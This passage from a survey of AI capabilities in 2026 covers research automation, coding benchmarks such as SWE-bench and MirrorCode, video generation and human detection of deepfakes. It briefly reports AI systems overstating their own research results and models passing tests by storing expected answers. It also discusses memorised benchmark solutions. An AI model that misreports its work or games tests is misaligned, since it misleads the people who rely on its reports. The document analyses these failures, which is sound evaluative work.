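A test with an objective measure gave a similar result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on an evaluation in which models try to invent a training technique as good as one that humans recently published in a paper the models have never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The article's subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise", which matters to anyone relying on a system's own account of its findings.

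Evidence from political science is more favourable, at least for part of the work. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In January, Hall had tested whether AI could collect data, analyse it and write up an empirical paper. Hall thought the results were a major development, but by November the same exercise seemed almost trivial.

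Hall and Myers also cite analyses that contradict the gloomier results. According to these analyses, AI has better taste in experiments than human experts, and its ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025. Part of the disagreement may come from tests measuring different skills, since it is easier to score how well AI designs an experiment for a given question than how well it chooses which question to study.

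There have also been individual successes. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to find and study an unsolved problem in entrepreneurship research, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, called the resulting research interesting and useful. Mollick also asked the model to start a business. It considered 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and proposed a service to tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester.

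### More papers and thinner ones

If AI can produce a complete-looking paper much faster than a valuable one, the number of papers should grow faster than the number of valuable ones. There are signs of this at arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv calls the limit a stopgap in response to AI and reports that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

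The doubling by itself proves little about quality, because the same number of excellent papers would also have strained the moderators. Their complaint about thin papers is better evidence, though moderators screen submissions without reviewing them in depth. The limit did not reduce the total, which suggests that the growth does not come mainly from a few people posting dozens of papers each.

### Which parts of the definition current systems meet

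Current systems come closest to meeting the standard for *true claims*. A leading model that is told to check its work, and given time to do so, can write a long text in which a knowledgeable reader finds no major errors, but it isn't safe to assume the same of an unchecked report.

AI-written reports partly pass on *supporting citations*. In mid-2025, between a tenth and a fifth of links failed to support the text, which an editor would not tolerate. But Wu greatly reduced invented claims by changing only the writing step, which suggests that much of this problem can be fixed without a better model.

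AI systems *cover* the explicit requirements of a request well and the unstated ones less well. In *original analysis*, they can process data, run experiments and often design a sound study, but they still misread their own results and persist with ideas that have failed.

AI-written reports do not yet meet the standard for *judgment*, so a whole report rarely achieves *acceptance*. Epoch's basic charts are an exception, but a chart is only one part of a report. The remaining faults are often quick to fix. Fable fixed each problem in the Auden project within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but found none of them on its own. An organisation that publishes AI-written reports therefore still needs an editor who knows the subject well enough to see what is wrong.

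## Code: from single functions to whole programs

A programmer can test whether a program works by running it, whereas an editor has to read a report to judge it. Since 2021, AI developers have used such tests to measure their models and to train them. In that time, the largest piece of software a model can write has grown from a single function to a program of 100,000 lines.

### One function at a time

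*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek, Jun and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code. It tested Codex on HumanEval, a new benchmark of 164 small programming problems. Each problem gives a function's name, its inputs and a description in English. One function, for example, must check whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold. The model writes the function, and a computer runs it against an average of about eight tests.

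Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one correct answer for about 70% of them.

The measure behind these figures is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers estimate it by generating n attempts, where n is at least k, and counting the number c that pass the tests:

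pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and three pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. Of the 252 possible sets of five attempts, 21 contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

The same model can therefore score 30% or 92% on the same problem depending on k, the number of attempts allowed, so a headline score that omits k means little. A high pass@5 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five attempts is right, though a computer can do that if it has good tests.

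By mid-2024 leading models solved more than 90% of HumanEval's problems on the first attempt, so the benchmark no longer distinguished between them. The problems were also very different from a programmer's daily work, because each description contained everything the model needed and a typical answer was a few lines long.

### Bugs in real projects

Most programmers work on software that already exists. The code is kept in a repository, a shared folder with a record of every change. A user's report of a fault or request for a feature is called an issue. A programmer submits a fix as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the main code.

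SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, is a benchmark built from 2,294 resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects (projects whose code anyone can read and reuse). The model received the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Its change then had to pass two sets of hidden tests, those that had failed before the real fix and those that had already passed.

Claude 2, the best model at first, resolved about 2% of the issues. It was severely limited because a search program chose which files it saw, and it had to write the whole fix in one go without running anything. *SWE-agent* (Yang et al., 2024) removed those limits by giving GPT-4 Turbo tools to browse, edit and run the code, which raised its score from 1.3% to 12.5%. The model itself was the same, so nearly all of the gain came from the software around it.

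### How a coding agent works

One SWE-bench task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task was to stop the login function from querying the database when nobody had supplied a username.

An agent starts by finding the relevant files. Django has thousands of files, too many to fit in the context window, so the agent searches for the function's name, opens the file that defines it and reads the code around it. It may also look for other code that calls the function, because a change could break that code. A careful agent then writes a short script that triggers the fault, to check later whether the fault is fixed.

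Next the agent *edits* the code. The real fix was two lines that made the function stop early if the username or password was missing. Some websites log people in by email address, which Django's function looks for a few lines further down. If the agent puts its check at the very top, the function would turn those users away.

The agent now *runs the tests*. If one of them covers logging in by email and fails, the agent *reads the error*, which gives the failing test and the line where it went wrong, works out that the check came too early, and moves it down. It *repeats* these steps until all the tests pass, then submits the change.

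Agents use simple tools for long coding jobs. Epoch AI, for example, gives agents in its long coding tests a command line, a text editor and a way to run the tests they are allowed to see. When the record of a long job outgrows the context window, the software running the agent condenses the older part so the agent can continue.

The loop corrects only mistakes that produce an error. If no test had covered logging in by email, the first version would have passed and the agent would have submitted it.

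### Why code is easier to train on than prose

Developers can also train an agent with the tests it uses to correct its work during a job. During reinforcement learning, a computer can run the tests on each of the agent's attempts in seconds or minutes, without a human. Repositories contain millions of past changes, many with tests, so developers can also create new training tasks easily.

Prose has no such check, so training a model to write reports still relies on people's preferences, which can reward a paragraph that merely looks good.

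Large programs can also give a model more detailed feedback than a report that gets a single mark at the end, since one mark shows little about which part was at fault. *ProgramBench Vetted*, from Vetto, a company that builds such tasks, points out that a program with many separate tests gives "dense" reward. An attempt that passes 600 of 1,000 tests scores better than one that passes 500, even though neither program is finished.

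However, this training depends on what the tests check. A model could pass a test for a sorting function by storing the expected answer instead of sorting, and training would reinforce that. Tests also rarely measure whether the code is easy to read, whether it repeats something already in the project, or whether a maintainer would want it. This suggests that models trained this way will be better at writing code that works than code that is well written, and the evidence on quality largely supports this.

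### The rise and fall of SWE-bench

Some SWE-bench tasks were impossible or unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three engineers checking each one. It kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. For about eighteen months, developers reported a score on SWE-bench Verified for almost every new model.

| Date | Model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
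| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 49% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% |

The June figure is from Digital Applied (2026), which also found that one model's score varied by 5.2 points depending on which of three agent programs ran it. Small differences in such tables are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

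OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark by the time of the last entry. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another, the tests covered three separate bugs that the real fix had dealt with, but the description mentioned only one.

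The other problem was that answers leaked into training data, because the projects' code and fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved a Django task whose tests required a setting the task didn't mention, `edit_only`, and its written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from Django's release notes. Claude Opus 4.5 could quote a programmer's comment from one of the fixes word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another task's description and solution when given only the task's ID.

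The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score 83.6%. A score of 95% means solving 475 tasks, including at least 57 faulty ones. A model might solve some of those through a lucky guess or an unusually thorough fix, but it more likely solved most of them from memory. The rise from 33% to about 75% still reflects a great deal of real progress, but the last twenty points are much weaker evidence of it.

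OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests lower scores by rejecting good solutions, while others raise them by checking too little to catch incomplete fixes. The human reviewers considered insufficient checking the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

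### Tests of whether the code is good enough to merge

Newer benchmarks try to measure whether a maintainer would accept the code. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, reports in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote the benchmark's tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Hidden tests check whether the code works, and a checklist from the maintainer covers matters such as style, the project's conventions and whether the agent changed things it should have left alone. AI Beat (2026) reports that FrontierCode wrongly passes bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro.

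Scores fell sharply under these rules. When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the hardest 50, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Cognition has since revised the benchmark, so new scores cannot be compared directly with the June figures. The main set in the revised version consists of the 100 hardest tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on this set in October, at 54.6%, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. The score is averaged over five attempts at each task and combines test results with marks for quality, so it does not mean that maintainers would merge 54.6% of the changes.

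Longer thinking does not always help. At its second-highest effort setting, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode and cost $14.19 per task. At the highest setting, it scored 45.7% and cost $44.70 per task (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2*). This may be because an agent with more time makes more unrequested changes, which FrontierCode penalizes.

Other benchmarks have moved to much longer jobs. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks from September 2026, each with up to 20 hours of running time. One task is to rewrite git, the standard tool for recording changes to code, in another programming language.

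### Whole programs

The clearest measurements of how large a program an agent can write come from a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR and launched in June 2026. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the agent gets a program that it can run but whose code it cannot read, along with the documentation and some example tests. It has to write a new program that behaves identically. The 25 programs to copy include file utilities, compression tools and interpreters for programming languages.

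An agent solves a task only if its program passes every one of hundreds or thousands of tests, with output that matches to the last character. The agent never sees about a third of the tests, so it cannot pass by storing the answers. It has no internet access, and when Epoch AI told agents to cheat if they could, none managed to.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. MirrorCode estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour for a 40-hour week, that would cost $8,000 to $68,000, or roughly 30 to 270 times as much. The best attempts passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one that involved an obscure date format.

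At launch, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The best models from a year earlier would have solved about 30%, all of them simpler programs. No model solved any of the largest tasks, although one attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI has since dropped the small programs from its regular ranking because models solve them too reliably for the results to be informative.

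Leaked answers are a concern here too, since the original programs are public. Agents succeeded on several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had memorised, so memorisation was probably not the main cause of success, though it may have helped.

Meta's ProgramBench, a similar benchmark from May 2026, produced very different results. Agents again had to rebuild programs they could run but not read, and none of the nine models Meta tested fully solved any of the 200 tasks. Some of the programs are enormous, such as the video software FFmpeg. But Meta stopped each attempt after a thousand steps or six hours, which is less than half the time Opus 4.7 spent on gotree. An AI agent also wrote the tests, and some of them may be unfair. Vetto built its revised version partly to fix duplicated tests and faulty environments. Two reasonable-looking benchmarks for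 the same skill can therefore produce completely different results in the same season, largely because of the time allowed and the quality of the tests.

#### A C compiler

In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the 100,000-line compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. It can compile several widely used databases and Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile large real programs.

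Carlini wrote none of the compiler but did a good deal of work on the setup in which the agents wrote it. Each agent claimed a task by leaving a note in a shared folder, so that no two would do the same one. This worked well while there were hundreds of independent tests to fix. When the agents moved on to compiling Linux, a single large task, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one. If the result failed, the fault had to lie in those files, and each agent could work on a different selection.

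The compiler relies on GCC for one part of starting up Linux, and the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked, and Carlini could not get the agents past this problem. Chris Lattner, who created one of the world's main compiler systems, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. In a passage quoted by the developer Simon Willison, Lattner compares it to a "competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might build.

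#### Video games

Hobbyists have long rebuilt the source code of old video games. A game is sold as machine instructions only, and the hobbyist tries to write readable code that compiles to exactly those instructions. A single game could take a team of volunteers years. By October 2026, AI agents were doing much of this work. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reports that decomp.dev, a site for such projects, was closing because AI had broken the community side of the hobby. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits agents because a computer can automatically compare the result with the original.

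The same is true of the other large builds. MirrorCode supplies a working program to copy, and Carlini had GCC and decades of compiler tests. A company that wants new software usually has neither a program to copy nor existing tests, and often finds out what it wants only after seeing a first version. These projects show how much correct code an agent can write once somebody has decided exactly what the code should do, but they are weaker evidence about jobs where making that decision is most of the work.

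Some projects had no perfect reference, but fewer details about them are public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped its engineers finish otherwise infeasible software migrations, which move a system from one technology to another. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* says that Fable 5.2 built an operating system from scratch.

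### The quality of the code

A common summary is that AI writes mediocre code on small codebases. The claims about quality and size have not held up equally well.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial run by METR. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. A random draw decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

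The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19% (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They accepted less than 44% of the code the AI suggested, and spent time reading and repairing what they did accept. This is strong evidence that early-2025 tools struggled with large codebases, and that programmers' own estimates of the time they save are unreliable. It does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general, because these developers knew their projects unusually well and had less to gain from help than a newcomer would.

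METR (2025) looked for the cause by letting an agent work alone on tasks of this kind and reviewing 15 of its attempts. Even when the agent's code passed all the human-written tests, a person would have needed another 26 minutes on average to make it ready to merge, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had taken for the whole job.

In a larger review in March 2026, four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects judged 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests (METR, 2026). That share ranged from half to two-thirds across individual models, LeadDev reports.

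Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review human fixes that the projects had already merged, and adjusted the AI's acceptance rate for how often they rejected those. If they had accepted 70% of the human fixes and 35% of the AI's, for example, the AI's adjusted rate would be 50%. The comparison is still a little hard on the agents, as METR acknowledges, because they had one attempt, whereas a human who submits a flawed change gets comments and tries again. The finding also covers only models from mid-2024 to late 2025, which are now at least a year old.

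Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat its randomized trial with newer tools, but many developers were reluctant to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for this reason. Others declined to take part. The remaining tasks were probably those where AI helped least. Even so, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both intervals include zero (the first runs from 38% less time to 9% more), so the trial cannot establish the size of the gain. METR thinks it likely that AI speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, and is redesigning the experiment.

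Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes merged between April 2025 and June 2026 into the public repository of OpenAI's coding agent, also called Codex. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged work that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. The estimates come from models, and few software teams have as much access to coding agents as this one, but the changes did go into a product that people use.

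"Small codebases" was therefore fair until about the middle of 2025 but is now wrong, because agents write programs of tens of thousands of lines and contribute to much larger ones. "Mediocre" is harder to dismiss. The best score on FrontierCode's hardest 100 tasks is a little over half. Anthropic's user guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, has a section on what to do when a coding agent repeats existing code instead of merging it. Such repetition is a fault because anyone who later changes one copy has to remember to change the other. In September, Anthropic still judged the previous version to be well below its own researchers and engineers (*System Card*, 2026).

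As of December 2026, the quality of an agent's code depends mainly on how much of what the user wants can be tested. Given a precise specification and thorough tests, agents produce large programs that work, often for a small fraction of what an engineer would cost. When a good change depends on a project's unwritten conventions, or on knowing which features to leave out, a maintainer still has reason to read the code before merging it.

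## Synthetic video and audio

People usually judge synthetic video and speech by whether they seem convincing, since neither can be run through a test suite as code can. Both have become more convincing very quickly.

### How a video generator works

Most leading video generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture or video remains.

Suppose a user asks for a five-second video of a woman drinking orange juice. At 16 frames a second and 1280 by 720 pixels, the clip has 81 frames, counting the opening one. Each pixel needs three numbers for its colour, so the whole clip takes 224 million numbers. Processing them directly would take far too much computation.

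The generator therefore works on a compressed version of the video. *Wan* (2025), the Chinese company Alibaba's technical report on its video model of the same name, describes two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder divides the width and height by eight and the number of frames by about four, and stores 16 numbers at each point of the resulting grid. The decoder turns this grid back into video. The juice clip shrinks to a grid of 21 by 90 by 160 points, or 4.8 million numbers, about 1/46 as many as in the original.

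The system then cuts the grid into *patches*, small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short stretch of time. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the report on the first Sora model, compares them to a language model's tokens. If each patch covers a two-by-two square of points in one layer of the grid, the juice clip has 75,600 patches. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes them all together, so any part of the clip can influence any other part.

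To learn how to remove noise, the network practises on real clips to which the developers have added some. *Scaling Zero-Shot Reference-to-Video Generation* (2025) describes the version of this training that Wan uses, called flow matching. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = E ‖v(zₜ, t, c; θ) − (ε − z₀)‖², where zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

- z₀ is the compressed version of a real clip.
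- ε is random noise of the same size.
- t is the share of noise in the mixture, between 0 and 1.
- zₜ is the noisy clip that the network receives.
- c is the text description, along with any reference pictures.
- θ stands for the network's parameters.
- v is the network's output, its estimate of the difference between the noise and the clip.
- ε − z₀ is the true difference.
- ‖ ‖² adds up the squared errors, and E averages them over many clips, noise samples and values of t.

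If a "clip" is the single number 2 and the noise is −1, the point halfway between them, at t = 0.5, is 0.5. Given that input, the network should output the noise minus the clip, which is −1 − 2 = −3. To generate a clip, the system starts at the noise and moves opposite to the network's estimate. With ten equal steps and perfect estimates, each step adds 0.3, and the value goes from −1 to 2.

In a real system the estimates are imperfect. Pure noise is compatible with any clip, so the first estimates point towards a blurred average of everything that fits the text. The early steps settle the layout and main movements, and later steps fill in the detail. After the last step, the decoder turns the grid into frames.

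The text can guide this process only if the network was trained on clips with good descriptions, and captions on web pages are often too short. OpenAI and Alibaba both trained a separate model to write detailed captions for their training videos. OpenAI also used a GPT model to expand users' short requests into long ones. Alibaba's first round of filtering removed about half of the original data, including blurred and very short clips.

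### Why consistency is the hard part

Every frame of a synthetic clip can look right while the clip as a whole is wrong. When a woman drinks a glass of juice, the glass has to keep its shape and the juice has to go down. If the camera turns away from a shelf and back again, the same things should be on it.

The network has learned only which patches tend to go together. It has no list of the objects in the scene and no rule that liquid cannot appear from nowhere. The training formula also averages errors over the whole clip, so a small object that changes shape adds little to the average, although a viewer may notice the change at once.

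Longer clips make the problem harder and require much more computation. If every patch can influence every other, 75,600 patches form 5.7 billion pairs, and a clip twice as long has four times as many pairs. Wan's decoder saves memory by decoding at most four frames at a time, and it carries over information from the previous group to keep the joins smooth. However, it cannot correct a glass that the generator has already drawn in two different shapes.

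OpenAI found that Sora's samples improved markedly as training compute increased, and that people and objects often persisted after being hidden or leaving the frame. Sora could show a man eating a burger and leaving bite marks in it. But it got the physics of shattering glass wrong, and food did not always change when somebody ate it. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* describes an error in a clip from OpenAI's own showcase, in which two pirate ships fight in a cup. The camera moved until the rim was out of frame, and then the rim rose out of the waves.

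### How sound joined the picture

The early Sora clips were silent. Developers first added sound in two stages, as *3MDiT* (2025) explains. One model made either the video or the soundtrack, and a second model then had to make the other to match whatever the first had produced.

Newer systems generate video and audio together. According to *MM-Sonate* (2026), an early system from 2023, MM-Diffusion, was limited by small training sets of roughly ten hours. The dominant design now runs a video transformer and an audio transformer side by side, and the two exchange information as they remove the noise. *Talker-T2AV* (2026) found that published systems of this kind run 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, so ten seconds of video would take about 17 minutes to nearly three hours.

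Other systems use a single transformer. In *JoVA* (2025), patches of video, pieces of sound and the words of the request share one attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that lets its inputs influence one another. This was enough for general sound effects, but matching lips to speech needed extra training specifically for that task.

Picture and sound can also match without being coordinated. If a user asks for an electric guitar, both halves of the system can follow the text separately and still agree. In *Beyond Co-Generation*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for coordination with requests that didn't specify the exact instrument. They asked four openly available models for a person playing "a musical instrument", then a string instrument, then a guitar, and made 100 clips from each request. One program identified the instrument in the picture and another identified the one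 in the sound.

Picture and sound matched less well as the requests became vaguer. For most of the models, the vaguest requests produced hardly a better match than when the researchers paired the picture from one clip with the sound from another. A viewer could see a violin and hear a trumpet. The leading commercial systems may do better, but the result shows why a polished demonstration made from a long, precise prompt is a poor guide to what a casual user will get.

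### Voice cloning

Voice cloning developed separately, using a method closer to that of language models. In January 2023, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* introduced VALL-E, a Microsoft model that could imitate a voice from a three-second sample.

VALL-E first turns speech into tokens, using a compression program from Meta called EnCodec. EnCodec divides a recording into 75 slices a second and matches each slice to the closest of 1,024 stored patterns. The match is only rough, so EnCodec uses a second set of 1,024 patterns to approximate what the first missed, and repeats this through eight sets. Each slice becomes eight tokens, so a three-second sample becomes 1,800.

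The model then receives a transcript of the sample, the new text to speak, and the sample's tokens. It predicts the first token of each following slice, one after another, much as a language model continues a text. A second network predicts the other seven tokens in each slice. The sample's tokens reflect the speaker's pitch and accent and the echo of the room, so a likely continuation has the same qualities. Finally, EnCodec's decoder turns the new tokens into a sound wave.

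Microsoft trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English speech by more than 7,000 people. Listeners scored its output 4.38 out of 5 for similarity to the speaker, compared with 4.5 for another real recording of the same person. It sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words. In June 2024, Microsoft reported that the model's successor, VALL-E 2, had reached human parity on two standard collections of recordings.

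Video generators have since gained this ability. *MM-Sonate* clones a voice while it generates the video. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes a video model that accepts up to three audio clips, nine images and three videos as references.

### From two seconds to thirty

Google's Imagen Video, from October 2022, made silent clips of about five seconds. In early 2023 the company Runway released Gen-1, which changed the style of existing footage. Runway (2025) calls it the first publicly available video generation model. The best-known clip of that spring, made with a model called ModelScope, appeared to show the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti. His face warped from frame to frame, and he stuffed writhing noodles into his mouth by hand.

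| Date | System | Longest clip | Resolution | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Imagen Video | 5 seconds | 1280 × 768 | No |
| March 2023 | ModelScope | 2 seconds | 256 × 256 | No |
| February 2024 | Sora (demonstration) | 60 seconds | 1080p | No |
| December 2024 | Sora (product) | 20 seconds | 1080p | No |
| May 2025 | Veo 3 | 8 seconds | 720p at launch | Yes |
| September 2025 | Sora 2 | 10 seconds at launch | 720p | Yes |
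| February 2026 | Seedance 2.0 | 15 seconds | 720p | Yes |
| November 2026 | MAGI-2 | 30 seconds | 1080p | Yes |

Most of the progress in video generation since Sora's demonstration in February 2024 has been in sound, movement and how closely models follow instructions. These are harder to chart than clip length, which is a misleading measure of progress because it fell over the same period. Sora's demonstration clips lasted one minute, but the product OpenAI sold ten months later stopped at 20 seconds. Veo 3's clips were shorter still, but their characters could speak.

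OpenAI presented Sora 2 mainly as an advance in simulating physics. In earlier models, a basketball that missed the hoop might jump into it anyway because the prompt mentioned a player scoring. In Sora 2, a missed shot could bounce off the backboard.

Seedance 2.0 improved movement further, according to its developer, ByteDance, whose evaluators scored six models from 1 to 5. It averaged 3.75 for movement, compared with 3.10 for Kuaishou's Kling 3.0, 2.73 for Google's Veo 3.1 and 2.69 for Sora 2 Pro. The evaluators considered the movement usable in nearly 98% of its clips but gave full marks to only about 10%. When animating a still picture, it scored 2.87 for everyday physical reactions, and ByteDance's report describes physical laws as difficult for every model.

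Public votes gave a similar result to the company's tests of its own product, which deserve some suspicion. On the website Arena, people watch two clips without knowing which models made them and vote for the one they prefer. In April 2026 Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video ranking with 1,450 points, 79 more than Veo 3.1. On Arena's scale, a lead of that size means winning about 61% of votes between the two models. By mid-November Seedance 2.0 had fallen to sixth place, according to *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the rankings.

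Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, released on 5 November, took first place in both of Arena's video rankings. It makes clips of up to 15 seconds, compared with 10 for the previous version, and Google says they have less "visual drift or morphing" (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Google also announced a 30% lower price (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). MAGI-2, released on 25 November, has 480 billion parameters, up from 114 billion in the preview version, but uses only 28 billion at a time. It costs 0.5 yuan a second (杨, 2026, *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布*), so a full 30-second clip costs 15 yuan, or about $2.

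#### What still goes wrong

In November, 魏琳华 gave the same difficult requests to four Chinese models: Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0 (*实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, 2026). All four still failed to properly show a woman winding spaghetti around her fork. In Vidu's video, the pasta lay loose on the plate, then was suddenly curled around the fork when she lifted it. Kling's video looked the most natural but left out the winding.

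Another request was for a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging steel balls where striking one end makes the ball at the other end swing out. Kling rendered this well, but Seedance made the motion too slow. Vidu's balls passed through each other and flew about after five seconds, and Wan's were wrong from the start.

The videos also had small continuity errors. In a fruit stall scene based on pictures the tester supplied, Kling turned the base of the scales green and changed the number on the display. Seedance lost a scooter and made a U-shaped magnet round. Wan got these props right, but the white flesh of its melon turned red as the melon moved toward a man's head. In a dance with nine set moves, Seedance and Wan performed all nine, while Kling skipped one. In Vidu's version, the text on a neon sign turned into gibberish.

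These were one tester's impressions of a few clips, so they don't give error rates. But the kind of fault has changed since 2023. Viewers could see for themselves that the face in the spaghetti clip was wrong, but only someone who had supplied the pictures would know that the scales should have had a different base.

### Whether people can tell

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined 56 studies with about 86,000 participants. Participants' average accuracy in detecting deepfakes was 55.5%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy was about 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio. Many of the studies used generators that are now several years old.

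Synthetic still pictures of faces became hard to tell from real ones before synthetic video and audio did. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Nightingale and Farid asked 315 people to judge whether faces were real or synthetic. Each person saw 128 faces, drawn from 400 real and 400 synthetic ones, and the group was right 48.2% of the time. A second group, which got some training and was told the right answer after each face, was right 59% of the time.

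Some synthetic faces even look more real than photographs. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller and colleagues, 2023) tested 124 people on white faces only. They judged 66% of the synthetic faces to be human, but only 51% of the real ones. Those who made the most mistakes tended to be the most confident. Gray and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 664 people. Ordinary participants recognised 31% of synthetic faces as synthetic, and people with an exceptional memory for faces recognised 41%. Five minutes of training on typical flaws, such as odd hairlines or the wrong number of teeth, raised these figures to 51% and 64%.

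*Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai et al., 2023) found that 529 people who listened to real and synthetic speech in English and Mandarin identified the synthetic clips 73% of the time. Newer voices are harder to detect. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners recognised a cloned voice as synthetic only about 60% of the time. When they heard a clone next to a recording of the real speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time.

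*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan et al., 2025) compared real voices, voice clones and synthetic voices that were not based on a particular person. Listeners judged 62% of the real voices, 58% of the clones and 41% of the other synthetic voices to be human. At those rates, listeners would be right 52% of the time in an even mixture of real voices and clones, the same accuracy that readers achieved with GPT-3's news articles.

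People can still tell real video from AI-generated video somewhat better than chance. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 made with three generators, including Veo 3. The average participant was right 60% of the time, or on about 22 of the 36 clips, compared with 18 expected from guessing. Participants judged historical and film scenes more accurately than nature scenes, which they often took for AI.

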